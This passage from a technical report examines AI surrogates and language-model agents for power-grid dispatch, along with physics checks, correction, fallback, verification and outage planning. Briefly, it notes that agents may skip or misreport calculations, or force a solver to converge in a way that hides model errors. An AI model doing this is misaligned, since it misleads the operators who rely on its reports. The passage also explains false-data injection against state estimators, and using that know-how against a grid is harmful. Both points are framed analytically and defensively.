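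They then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, on 100 solved cases from each test grid. On the Texas grid, its warm starts cut the iterations needed to finish 90 of 100 new cases from 422 to 103. On a 10,000-bus grid that was not in the original training set, the number fell from 295 to 87. On a 6,470-bus grid, its warm starts did no better than the solver's ordinary starting point. The possible gain is also limited, because the solver takes a median of 26 iterations to confirm the exact answer even when it starts from it.

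*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) independently tested the released GridSFM model and found smaller gains. The model was fine-tuned on 1,000 solved cases for each of two synthetic grids, and the solver was timed from the model's starting points on 50 scenarios per grid. The solver ran 1.55 times as fast on a 500-bus South Carolina grid and 1.12 times as fast on a 2,000-bus Texas grid, though the Texas result was not statistically significant. Starting from a simple DC solution gave speedups of 1.48 and 1.17, so the neural network added little. Without fine-tuning, GridSFM's starting points made the South Carolina cases take nearly four times as long.

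Whenever the solver converged from both the warm start and the ordinary start, it reached the same cost, so a bad starting point mostly wastes time. But one Texas run exceeded its 120-second limit. Live dispatch would therefore need a fallback, such as a second solver running from an ordinary start.

Dropping constraints is riskier. A model predicts which limits or contingencies matter, and the optimiser ignores the rest. Alizadeh and colleagues' screen picks the contingencies relevant to the dispatch in this way. If the model drops a limit that matters, the optimiser will tend to break it, because sending more power over a constrained line is often the cheapest option. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, suppose the generators at the far end are cheaper than those in the city. An optimiser that ignored the loss of lines A and B would raise the transfer above the secure 900 megawatts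 for as long as that saved money. Only a full contingency analysis of the finished plan would catch the mistake.

In unit commitment, a model can predict each plant's on/off decision from similar past days. The solver can change these decisions if it uses them as hints, but if the software fixes them in advance to save time, the solver can't start a plant that the model wrongly left off.

A model can also serve as a constraint in the optimisation. *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (2025) uses a neural network inside the optimiser to predict the lowest frequency at each bus after a contingency, which would otherwise require a simulation. If the network overestimates this frequency for a low-cost plan, the optimiser is likely to select that plan. The experiment compared ways of solving the problem on a small grid with one contingency, but did not test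 the neural network's accuracy.

### Surrogates that output the plan

Designers train a surrogate on thousands of solved cases to produce a dispatch plan from the same information the optimiser uses. The surrogate does not solve the equations, so its plan may violate them.

Bhan and colleagues give one reason the errors are hard to eliminate. The set of workable plans can consist of separate pieces, with no workable plan between them, and a slight rise in demand may move the best plan from one piece to another. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so for some levels of demand it must output a plan in the gap. Bhan and colleagues train their model on a relaxed problem, which allows a violation of size *s* but adds a penalty of *ρ* log(1 + *s*) to the cost. They prove that the relaxed problem has no such gaps, but its solutions can still contain violations, so they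 also add a repair step that moves a prediction to a nearby workable plan.

Kemabonta and colleagues measured how far GridSFM's unrepaired predictions were from workable plans. They ran 500 scenarios on each grid, varying demand, renewable output and line ratings, and including single outages. The cost gap in the table is the difference between the predicted plan's cost and the solver's. The mismatch is the active power that the predicted flows leave unaccounted for at the worst bus in each scenario. Both columns give the median over scenarios.

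| Solved cases used for fine-tuning | Texas: cost gap | Texas: worst mismatch | Texas: scenarios with an overload | South Carolina: cost gap | South Carolina: worst mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% | 46.0% | 325 MW |
| 10 | 0.87% | 164 MW | 99.8% | 4.51% | 166 MW |
| 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% | 8.56% | 59 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.36% | 56.5 MW | 17.9% | 1.08% | 56 MW |

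Developers most often advertise the cost gap, but here it is a poor guide to safety. The Texas version with the smallest gap still overloaded a line in nearly a quarter of scenarios. In South Carolina, every prediction from every version overloaded at least one line, and the version trained on 1,000 cases overloaded a median of 32 lines. A real grid can't have a mismatch of 89 megawatts at a bus. If the generators followed the plan, the actual flows would differ from the predicted ones, and automatic control would change some generators' output to restore the balance, leaving the grid in a state that nobody had studied.

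GridSFM also estimates whether a workable plan exists, but the estimate was not a useful warning. The reference solver failed on 2 scenarios in Texas and 12 in South Carolina. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, no version flagged either Texas scenario. In South Carolina, the version without fine-tuning flagged all 500 scenarios and the version trained on 1,000 cases flagged none.

These results don't rule out better surrogates. Kemabonta and colleagues scored the released model's raw predictions of voltages, angles and outputs. Bhan and colleagues describe a design that predicts only the active outputs and voltage settings and uses a power flow to calculate the rest, which should remove most of the mismatch but not necessarily the overloads. Conventional software can also produce bad plans. In Kemabonta and colleagues' test, one of the three conventional AC solvers returned plans that exceeded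 line ratings in 98.8% of the South Carolina scenarios. A utility should therefore test the solver it uses for its physics check as well as the AI.

Larger grids tend to produce larger violations. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared surrogates using 300,000 solved cases per grid. Its violation score combines power mismatches and line overloads and adjusts for the number of buses. For a model trained only to match the solver's answers, the score rose from about 0.06 on a 30-bus grid to 0.69 on 118 buses and 15.4 on 500, then levelled off at 15.6 on 2,000. Errors also tended to be larger at buses with many connections and when demand was high, which is often when the grid has least margin.

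The training method made a large difference. Jin and colleagues trained models on 30-bus and 57-bus grids and tested them on a 118-bus grid. The model trained only to match answers scored 26.3, while a different design, trained with a penalty for violations, scored 0.9. Adding an explicit incentive to cut costs instead made the plans cheaper and the violations larger.

Average scores can hide very large errors. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) tested four research models trained on a 500-bus grid and found that none of their predictions satisfied the AC equations and limits within a tight tolerance. For the best model, the largest mismatch at any bus was 33.5 per unit at the 95th percentile of test scenarios. On the customary 100 MVA base, that is 3,350 megawatts or megavars, more than most power plants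 produce. These were small experimental models with limited training, so the figure is weak evidence of how the best available surrogates perform.

Peng and Nair's main experiment tested whether surrogates give the same answer when the same grid is described differently. They renumbered buses, reordered rows in the data, and split one generator into two equivalent ones, none of which alters the physical problem. Each of the 17 configurations, two trained models and 15 untrained ones, failed at least 6 of 13 such tests. Reordering the rows changed the cost of GridSFM's plans by a median of 23.4% of the solver's cost. Peng and Nair traced some of the problem to a programming bug and to features that depend on the order of the data, but they have not tested a repaired version. An operator's network model changes whenever someone adds or renames equipment, so a surrogate could start giving different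 plans after a routine database update.

Surrogates can also be wrong when the network itself changes. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) points out that removing a line changes the relationship between generation and flows, even if every generator and customer behaves as before. A surrogate fitted to the intact network has learned only the old relationship, so its accuracy on thousands of ordinary days is little evidence that it will be accurate during a week when a line is out for maintenance. Some surrogates take the list of connections as an input, but they still need testing on the planned outages.

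GridSFM and the LUMINA models also learn from AC optimal power flow without post-contingency limits. Their training data may include grids that have already lost a line, but nothing requires their plan for the intact grid to withstand that loss. Even a model that copied the optimiser perfectly could therefore recommend the insecure 1,000-megawatt transfer in the three-line example.

The main argument for accepting these errors is speed. On an ordinary processor, GridSFM took 1.32 seconds on the Texas grid, while the two fastest conventional solvers took 3.39 and 6.25 seconds. All three are fast enough for five-minute dispatch, although a security-constrained calculation takes longer. The argument is stronger for planners who want to compare thousands of possible days. They can use surrogates to run many cases at once on graphics processors, then solve the important ones again with a conventional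 solver.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent takes a request in ordinary words, chooses and runs software tools, reads the results and writes a report or recommendation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives an example on a 14-bus test grid. The user asks for a power flow and any voltage violations. The agent loads the grid, runs a conventional AC solver and calls a third tool to compare the voltages with limits of 0.95 and 1.05. It then reports three buses with voltages above the upper limit.

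The solver does the mathematics, so errors come from how the agent uses it. If the agent sets the upper limit too high in the third call, a correct calculation can miss real violations. If someone asks whether the 230-kilovolt line can be taken out of service in April and the agent loads today's network, the power flow will converge, but the result will describe today's grid instead of April's. The agent may also skip a calculation or misreport its result. A reviewer therefore needs the full record of tool calls, including the network model and the limits.

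Language models without tools are much less reliable. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 power-system questions and judged 39% of the answers correct. On questions about which limits a grid would violate, only 22% were correct. Several small models pulled the average down. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 73.5% overall and 62.5% on limits, and newer models would probably score higher. When a question lacked information needed to answer it, the ten models gave an acceptable response only 41% of the time. GPT-5.4 did better in follow-up experiments where it was given power-flow results and verified network data.

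*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026) tests agents that have tools. The agent must find the most damaging pairs of line outages on a 39-bus grid, using the DC approximation. There are 1,035 pairs, and the agent may run the full calculation on only 80. It then submits up to 20 pairs, and a hidden program recalculates everything. The agents differed in how many dangerous pairs they found, whether they wasted checks on duplicates, and whether they submitted a report at all.

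Mylonas and colleagues count a dangerous pair as "false-safe" if the agent omits it from its report or includes it without running the calculation. The measure is useful because it gives no credit for lucky guesses. But the test classes 52 pairs as dangerous and lets the agent report only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of about 62%. An operator who adopted the measure would need to let the agent report every dangerous pair it found.

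Agents can also repair calculations. *RestoreBench* (2026) asked language models to fix 46 versions of a 118-bus grid on which the power flow would not converge. Agents that could use the simulator generally succeeded more often than a plain chatbot. Teams of agents cost more without consistently doing better. But convergence is a risky target. If an agent had made MISO's state estimator converge in 2003 by adjusting demand, it would have hidden the error in the network model.

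### What grid operators use

NERC's 2024 survey of AI use cases provides a dated baseline. On a scale of 0 to 5, its 47 respondents gave load forecasting an average of 2.83 and the generation of switching orders 1.08. The respondents were a small fraction of the organisations on NERC's register, and the averages don't show how many had a tool in daily use. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey of about 110 experts, 63% of whom considered machine learning important for operating the grid, particularly for forecasting and for improving human decisions. T&D World's *Survey*, on flexible demand, found that half of respondents were exploring AI forecasts to improve dispatch. This result covers exploration rather than use, so it can't show whether NERC's scores have risen.

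Forecasting is the clearest example of AI in production use. Tongxin Zheng, of New England's grid operator, calls load forecasting the most successful application of AI in grid operations. Utility Dive reports that utilities already use deep learning to forecast demand and weather. Verdict reports that the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has had success with an AI load forecast, but the article gives no error figures.

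ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two applications that the Texas grid operator already uses. One forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices. The first could affect dispatch directly, because a battery that holds less energy than forecast can't sustain its planned output for long. ERCOT presents faster decision support for operators as a potential benefit and describes language models as promising when they have expert oversight.

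Two pilots at PJM worked technically but did not enter service. According to Walter and colleagues, volunteers there built a machine-learning forecast of the power PJM would exchange with its neighbours. It performed very well on some connections, but PJM had no dedicated staff to maintain it and ended the project. The other pilot detected unusual patterns in local demand as a storm crossed the region. PJM dropped it because operators couldn't tell from the patterns what to do.

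A third PJM project concerned emergencies. During a storm in 2022, PJM ordered a utility to cut off customers in advance to reduce the risk of cascading failure. The utility had 16 transmission outages, and PJM's tools were built for one contingency and one overloaded element. Researchers developed a method that calculates how much demand to cut when several limits are at risk, and uses machine learning to suggest which distribution lines to disconnect. The method worked in tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it.

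Newer tools for operators mostly retrieve information or suggest options. PJM tested a chatbot that searches its manuals, CAISO has run a pilot on outage information, and TenneT's GridOptions suggests switching actions to Dutch operators. A briefing from ISON (2024), a network of system operators in several countries, describes custom chatbots for company policies and desk procedures, but describes AI decision support for operations as still at the research stage. None of these accounts describes a surrogate or a language model setting a live dispatch.

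Several larger projects are still research or funding announcements. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, a research platform from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that would connect a language model to a simulated copy of the grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

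Security rules may also slow the move from research to control rooms. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide presentation, states that NERC's CIP standards do not currently allow cloud services. It proposes a model small enough to run on a laptop at the operator's site. A utility that chose such a model could not rely on test results from a larger cloud model and would have to measure the smaller model's errors separately.

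## Checking and correcting an AI dispatch plan

A surrogate's dispatch plan can break limits that an optimiser would have enforced, so it needs testing before it reaches the generators. Suppose the city in the three-line example needs 1,200 megawatts, and an AI proposes to import 930 over the lines and generate the other 270 in the city. Software can test the input data, run an AC power flow and then a contingency study, correct the plan if it fails, and discard it if no correction works.

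### Testing the inputs

The simplest tests compare each input with a plausible range and each timestamp with the clock. A reading of 2,000 megawatts on a line rated for 600 is probably a meter fault, and a breaker position from ten minutes ago may be out of date. A reading that hasn't changed for several minutes may be frozen, even if its timestamp is recent. The software should also reject inputs outside the range of the AI's training data.

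Inputs that pass a range test can still mislead a neural network. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) used an optimiser to search within normal input bounds for cases that mislead a network that predicts power flows on a 14-bus grid. In one case, after the voltage setting at a single bus was changed by 0.04 of nominal, the network predicted that the voltage at another bus would stay above its lower limit of 0.94, but the power-flow equations gave 0.90. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. A network like this is a poor substitute for a conventional solver in the physics check.

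The state estimator is meant to detect faulty meters. Its usual test takes the difference between each reading and the estimated value, divides it by the difference expected from normal meter error, and discards the reading with the largest result. This works well when one meter fails and others nearby measure related quantities, but it can discard a correct reading when the network model is wrong. Suppose lines A, B and C supply a city with 900 megawatts. Line A is out of service, but the model shows it in service. B carries 600 megawatts and C carries 300. According to the model, flows on A, B and C should be in the ratio 2:2:1, so A's correct reading of zero fits worst and the test discards it. The other two readings then fit the model exactly, and the estimator calculates a total flow of 1,500 megawatts, including 600 on the disconnected line. Meter readings at the power plants would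 not match this total, but the software will find the real error only if it also tests whether a different line status fits the readings better.

An attacker can falsify readings so that they leave no trace in the remainders. In the DC approximation, the readings are *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *H* comes from the network model, *x* is the state and *e* is the meter error. If the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, the estimate *x̂* moves by *c* and the remainders stay the same:

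(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

If the real transfer were 930 megawatts, the attacker would lower the readings on A and B from 372 to 360 and the reading on C from 186 to 180. The false readings fit the model perfectly and show a secure transfer of 900 megawatts. The attacker needs to know the network model and control every meter whose reading would contradict the false ones, including those at the power plants and in the city. A few well-protected meters on a separate communication channel can therefore defeat the attack.

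Authentication also helps, because it shows that a message came from a particular device and that nobody altered it on the way, though it cannot establish that a meter is accurate. Georgia Tech (2026) describes GridLogic, an AI tool for grid operators that adds authentication and independent security verification. Outside testers had not yet tried to break into the system when Georgia Tech published its account in August 2026.

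### Power flow and contingency study

The power flow calculation uses only the AI's settings that generators can follow, their active outputs and voltages. It solves the AC equations for everything else, so it doesn't use any flows or other voltages that the AI predicted. The software then checks the results against the limits, including the output of the generator at the reference bus, which makes up any power imbalance in the plan.

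Surrogate models that do well in familiar conditions can fail an AC power flow check almost every time in unfamiliar ones. *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) reports on three research models trained on a 14-bus grid with each load within 10% of its normal value, then tested on 1,000 cases in each of five conditions. The table gives the share of plans that met every limit in an AC power flow.

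| Condition | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Load shifted between areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

FSNet did better probably because it runs a procedure that reduces violations each time it produces a plan, while the other two rely mainly on what they learned in training. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on larger grids. On a 118-bus grid, the prediction error of the top-ranked AC method rose from 0.3% in ordinary conditions to 87% when the grid was heavily loaded and congested. In those conditions, the methods that stayed within limits did so largely because of corrections made after the prediction.

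The 930-megawatt plan passes the basic power flow check, with 372 megawatts on A, 372 on B and 186 on C. The contingency study keeps the generator outputs fixed for every listed outage. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026) formulates the security-constrained problem the same way, using one set of outputs for all scenarios and separate voltage angles for each. If A fails, B carries two-thirds of the transfer, or 620 megawatts, so the plan fails the study because B is rated for only 600.

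### Correcting the plan

The correction looks for the secure plan closest to the one the AI proposed. If *p̂*ᵢ is the AI's output for generator *i*, the problem is to minimise

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ)²

subject to the same power balance, generator limits and line limits as the dispatch problem, including the post-contingency limits. The weight *w*ᵢ is larger for generators that are costly or slow to adjust. For the city, let *p*₁ be the transfer and *p*₂ the local generation, with equal weights. The problem is then to minimise

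(*p*₁ − 930)² + (*p*₂ − 270)²

subject to

*p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1,200

⅔ *p*₁ ≤ 600

The limit on B allows a transfer of at most 900 megawatts, so the answer is *p*₁ = 900 and *p*₂ = 300. The city's generators must produce 30 more megawatts and reach that output in time. If they can produce only 290 megawatts, no plan can both supply the whole city and withstand the loss of A. Operators would have to find 10 megawatts elsewhere or cut off customers.

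The corrected plan also has to go back through the AC power flow and the contingency study, because the correction used the DC approximation and thermal limits, which don't check voltage. The earlier voltage calculation showed that, with a 900-megawatt transfer, the city's voltage would collapse after the loss of A if the city had no equipment to support it.

The correction depends on how distance is measured. Minimizing squared changes spreads the adjustment over many generators, whereas minimizing absolute changes tends to concentrate it in a few, which is easier for operators to carry out. *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (2025) splits each adjustment into an increase and a decrease and allows renewable plants only to decrease.

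Afrin and Ardakanian tested a simple correction. After each power flow, their program calculates how every generator setting affects the total violation, then moves the settings in the direction that reduces it. It runs at most 40 power flows. On the 14-bus grid, it repaired every failed plan from all three models. The whole process averaged 64 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 220 for a conventional solver. However, the search is not guaranteed to succeed, and it does not account for cost or post-contingency limits.

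Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UNION*, report results on grids of realistic size. Their neural network predicts generator settings, a solver completes the AC power flow, and a further step adjusts the generators to remove violations. They trained one model on seven grids, including the 4,492-bus Korean transmission grid. The final plans met every modelled limit in 99.56% of test cases and cost 1.23% more on average than the reference solution. On the three largest grids, each plan took 108 to 114 milliseconds. Some test grids had already lost a line or a generator, but the method doesn't require plans to withstand the next loss, so the plans would still need a contingency study.

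Tests of correction methods sometimes leave out the hardest cases. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) presents a network that learns to turn a DC dispatch into a nearby AC-feasible one, with tests on grids of up to 9,241 buses. Its line-outage tests exclude cases where the DC problem had no optimal solution or the AC equations were badly conditioned, meaning that small errors could change the answer greatly. Operators would most need a reliable correction in cases like these.

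Designers can also build the correction into the neural network. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes repair layers, which adjust a prediction until it satisfies chosen constraints. For example, a layer could raise every generator's output by the same share of its spare capacity until supply equals demand. This guarantees the balance, but it could still overload a line.

### Falling back to another plan

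Even a good correction method sometimes fails. California's grid operator issues a dispatch plan every five minutes, or 288 a day. If 0.44% of them broke a limit, as in Park and colleagues' tests, the operator would need a fallback plan more than once a day on average. Operators should therefore test the fallback method as thoroughly as the AI.

The usual fallback is a conventional optimiser. It should start at the same time as the AI, because too little time may be left if it starts only after the AI's plan has failed. Its plan goes through the same power flow and contingency study as the AI's plan.

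If the optimiser also fails or runs late, the operator can keep the last plan that passed and let automatic generation control follow small changes in demand. But that plan was safe only for the network as it was when the software tested it. If line A fails, the 900-megawatt plan that was secure five minutes earlier exceeds the new 400-megawatt limit. Software should therefore recheck the plan against the current network before the operator keeps it. If the plan fails that check, operators have to act directly, for example by ordering city generators to increase output or by cutting off customers.

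The operator also needs a rule for how long to stay on the fallback. An AI that fails one check because of a stale reading might be fine in the next interval, but three failures in an hour suggest that conditions now differ from those in its training data. A reasonable rule would take the AI out of service after the third failure until an engineer finds the cause.

### Proving a bound on the worst violation

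The checks described so far test one plan at a time. Formal verification instead analyses the neural network before it enters service and tries to prove that no input in a given set can make its plan exceed a limit by more than a stated amount.

Most of these networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function, max(0, *z*), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a very small network chooses the transfer for the three-line example. City demand is 1,000 + *x* megawatts, with *x* between 0 and 200, and the network's output is

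*T* = 850 + max(0, *x* − 100) − max(0, *x* − 140)

The aim is to prove that *T* never exceeds 900. The crudest method bounds each term separately. The first maximum is at most 100 and the second is at least 0, which only proves that *T* is at most 950.

A better method encloses each maximum between straight lines. Over this range, max(0, *x* − 100) is never above *x*/2, and max(0, *x* − 140) is never below (*x* − 140)/2. Substituting these lines gives

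*T* ≤ 850 + *x*/2 − (*x* − 140)/2 = 920

This bound is still too high, so the verifier splits the range at *x* = 140. Below that point, the second maximum is zero and the first is at most 40. Above it, both maxima are active and *T* is exactly 890. The bound is therefore 890 in both halves, which proves the claim. Real verifiers apply the same steps to thousands of these functions and may need a huge number of splits.

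The first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems, according to *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), turned the neural network into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable recording whether each activation function is active. It could find the range of inputs that a network classified as safe and identify misleading inputs. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) added layers that calculate the largest violation across all limits, so that one run could cover them all. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) addressed exact verification for large grids, because dispatch networks act as black boxes whose worst-case performance over all possible inputs is hard to assess.

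Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended verification to all the AC limits on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their networks predict the voltage at every bus, and formulas then give the line currents and generator outputs. Their program searches for the smallest bound it can prove by running the verifier on a threshold, then lowering the threshold if the proof succeeds and raising it if the proof fails. They also trained some networks with a penalty on a quickly calculated version of this bound. The table shows the largest violations for these networks in 5,000 test cases and over the whole input range. Voltages are fractions of nominal.

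| Buses | Generator limit: worst in tests | Generator limit: proved bound | Voltage limit: worst in tests | Voltage limit: proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 30 MW | 73 MW | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 148 MW | 232 MW | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 370 MW | 1,720 MW | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 76 MW | 466 MW | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound. On the 57-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues also proved that the network's predicted currents never exceed a line limit. The voltage bounds are too loose for operation, since a bound of 0.35 allows voltages far beyond what equipment can tolerate. Generator violations matter less because software can cap each generator's output, although other generators must then cover the shortfall.

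An ordinary training penalty discourages violations in the training examples but gives no guarantee for the inputs between them. Giraud and colleagues trained a second 793-bus network with ordinary penalties only. Its worst generator violation in the tests was 75 megawatts, almost the same as in the table, but the lowest upper limit the verifier could prove within its time limit was 382,000 megawatts, about 29 times the grid's normal demand. The network would never produce a violation that large in practice, but the test results and penalties could not rule out violations much larger than 75 megawatts.

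Average error is even weaker evidence of safety. Liu and colleagues found that a simple linear model of DC dispatch on a 300-bus grid matched the optimal cost to within 0.003% while breaking network limits. If 5,000 random test cases produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.06% at 95% confidence. At 288 plans a day, that would allow about 63 plans with violations a year, even if real conditions matched the test data.

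A proved bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs stay within fixed ranges. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) notes that a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, accepts only a box-shaped set, in which each input has its own upper and lower bound. Giraud and colleagues let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The live system therefore needs a range test that rejects anything outside the box.
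- The network connections match those in the proof. Dogoulis et al. (2024), in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, found that leading AI models for grid operation lost significant accuracy after a line disconnected. In the small example above, the proof that *T* stays below 900 is useless once line A is out and the limit is 400.
- The proof covers the right limits. Giraud and colleagues' limits apply to the intact grid, so even a bound of zero would not show that a plan is N-1 secure.
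- The predicted voltages describe the real grid. On the 793-bus grid, the loads implied by the verified network's voltages matched actual demand at individual buses only 85% on average for active power and 72% for reactive power. The real grid would therefore settle in a different state from the one in the proof.

A design that predicts generator settings and uses a power-flow solver to calculate the rest avoids the mismatch. But the solver works by repeated correction, and Giraud and colleagues' verifier cannot trace bounds through that process. For this design, they could bound the generators' active outputs and voltages but not the line flows.

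Computing time also limits the method. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the verifier gains speed by enclosing the network's behaviour in a simpler region instead of solving it exactly. If that region is too large and time runs out before the verifier has split the problem enough times, the result is "unknown", which an operator should treat as a failure to prove safety.

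Verification could also bound the largest correction any plan might need, which would tell operators how much spare generation to keep available. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, found the exact worst case for grids of 3 and 14 buses. On 37-bus grids, the gap between the proved bound and the worst case found was still at least 55%.

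Searching for bad cases is easier than proving that none exist. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied neural networks that choose which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. They searched for inputs that would cut off the most customers even after operators had made the best possible changes to generation. The search always found worse cases than random sampling did, but a case found this way shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. A developer can use the search to find faults, but a safety case needs either a proof that the worst case stays within a stated limit or a check on every live plan.

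For now, checking every plan is a stronger option than relying on proved bounds for AC dispatch, which are too loose and cover only one network at a time. A contingency study can test each plan on the latest model of the grid.

### What makes a check independent

A physics check is most useful when it can catch errors that the AI could not avoid. This requires separate code and measurements, separately maintained network data, and the authority to block a plan.

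Checking the plan with separate code protects against programming errors. But if developers trained the AI on solutions from the same solver they use for the check, the check will miss mistakes in how that solver models transformers. Rerunning the AI, or running another neural network trained on the same data, gives even less protection.

Separate network data matters more, because even a perfect solver can approve an unsafe plan if its network data is wrong. The solver calculates the largest violation a plan would cause on the network in its model, but the grid's safety depends on the real network. Take the corrected 900-megawatt plan and suppose again that A is out of service while the model shows it in service. In the model, the loss of A puts 600 megawatts on B, exactly its rating, so the violation is zero. In the real network, the loss of B puts all 900 megawatts on C, 500 over its rating.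 A more accurate solver would give the same answer, because the error is in the network data.

Keeping two complete network models is expensive, and both may contain the same error if their teams copy from the same outage report. A cheaper approach is to compare the line statuses in one model with a source the AI does not use, such as the crews' switching logs or the neighbouring operator's model. In 2003, MISO had to phone a neighbouring operator to correct its state estimator.

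Measurements can reveal the wrong status before the new plan takes effect. If 300 megawatts are flowing to the city at the time, the model predicts 120 on line B, but a meter there would read 200. That reading is independent evidence only if the state estimator has not already discarded or adjusted it.

If a check has the authority to block, a plan that fails the check cannot reach the generators unless someone with the right to override it does so and records the reason. A warning on a screen is weaker because an operator can miss it. In 2011, the Imperial Irrigation District's contingency analysis had already shown the danger, but its operator was not watching the display.

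Engineers use a similar approach in nuclear power. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) suggests that if an AI has limited inputs and outputs and works alongside traditional systems, the safety claim may rest on those systems instead of the AI. It also asks whether new common-cause failures could undermine this separation. For dispatch, the argument would be that the AI may propose any plan because an independent check will stop the unsafe ones. The safety case would then need much less evidence about the neural network and much more about the check.

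### Comparison with present practice

Supporters of AI dispatch can reply that it is unfair to demand more of an AI than of conventional tools, which also approximate the grid and share data with their checks. They are right about the conventional tools. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) reports the smallest adjustments needed to make conventional DC dispatch plans satisfy the AC equations and limits on a public library of test grids. On average, generators with 15.6% of total capacity had to change their output, and the plans cost 1.10% more than a full AC solution. On a 6,515-bus grid, 152 generators had to change. The real costs are probably higher because operators do not find the smallest adjustment. Johnson and Shin did not test machine-learning surrogates, so these figures don't show whether AI or conventional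 plans need more correction.

A fair comparison would run AI and conventional plans for the same days through the same check, then compare the violations, the size of the corrections and the number of fallbacks. The days should include some with heavy demand and some with lines out for maintenance. *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of the field, raises the similar question of how a model's errors affect the grid. If the AI did as well as the conventional optimiser on these measures, there would be a good case for using it to produce the plans instead.

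The argument about shared data is weaker, because a wrong line status can just as easily make a conventional optimiser produce a bad plan and its check miss the problem. Fixing the data would benefit both approaches. But the optimiser enforces the limits in its model before the contingency study begins. Replacing it with a surrogate removes that step, so the contingency study has to catch errors that the optimiser would never have made. To match present practice, the surrogate therefore needs to be followed by a stronger check or a correction step that enforces the same limits.

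A full check can be done within five minutes on many grids, but it uses much of that time. Suppose an AC power flow takes 0.1 seconds and the list has 5,000 contingencies. One processor would need about 500 seconds, and 20 processors would need about 25 seconds. If the plan fails and the software corrects it, a second check takes another 25 seconds. Testing the most dangerous contingencies first helps reject a bad plan quickly, but approving a plan still requires testing the whole list.

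The fallback may take longer than the check. Johnson and Shin cite a case in which a graphics processor took about 16 seconds to solve an AC optimal power flow with 78,484 buses, without post-contingency limits. A conventional processor took about 390 seconds, which is longer than the dispatch cycle. An operator of a grid that size would need the faster hardware or a DC fallback with its own correction.

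These times weaken the case for surrogates in five-minute dispatch. On the 2,000-bus Texas grid, GridSFM was about two seconds faster than the fastest conventional solver. If checking the plan takes 25 seconds either way, those two seconds make little difference. Skipping the check would save far more time but would remove the main evidence that the plan is safe.

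## AI in outage planning, and the checks before work begins

Software can test a dispatch plan directly because the plan is a list of numbers, but an outage plan begins as a form that a person fills in, partly in prose. Planners or their software must convert the form into a change in the network model before they can run a contingency study. If they make a mistake in the conversion, the study may cover the wrong line or the wrong day.

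### From request to approval

When requesting an outage, the owner of a Californian line picks one of 12 categories for the nature of the work, such as "relay work" or "out of service", and enters the equipment and times in fixed fields. Other relevant details go in a free-text box. If switches will change position partway through the job, CAISO requires a separate request for each set of switch positions.

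When RC West studies an outage request and finds a reliability problem, it marks the request "Conflicts Identified". The companies can then move the dates or write an operating plan, which might cap the transfer while the line is out. CAISO requires the plan to be specific to the outage, so a company can't send a 100-page manual without pointing to the relevant steps. If nobody resolves the conflict before the deadline, RC West denies the request.

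Planners generally prioritize requests in the order they arrive, but they also consider warranty terms, seasonal limits such as those in protected areas for migratory birds, and links to other jobs. If CAISO has to cancel planned work for reliability, it first asks for volunteers to reschedule and lets them keep their priority. It then cancels the lowest-priority outages. An owner that moves its work outside the original period can lose its priority. Owners may cancel at any time before the work starts.

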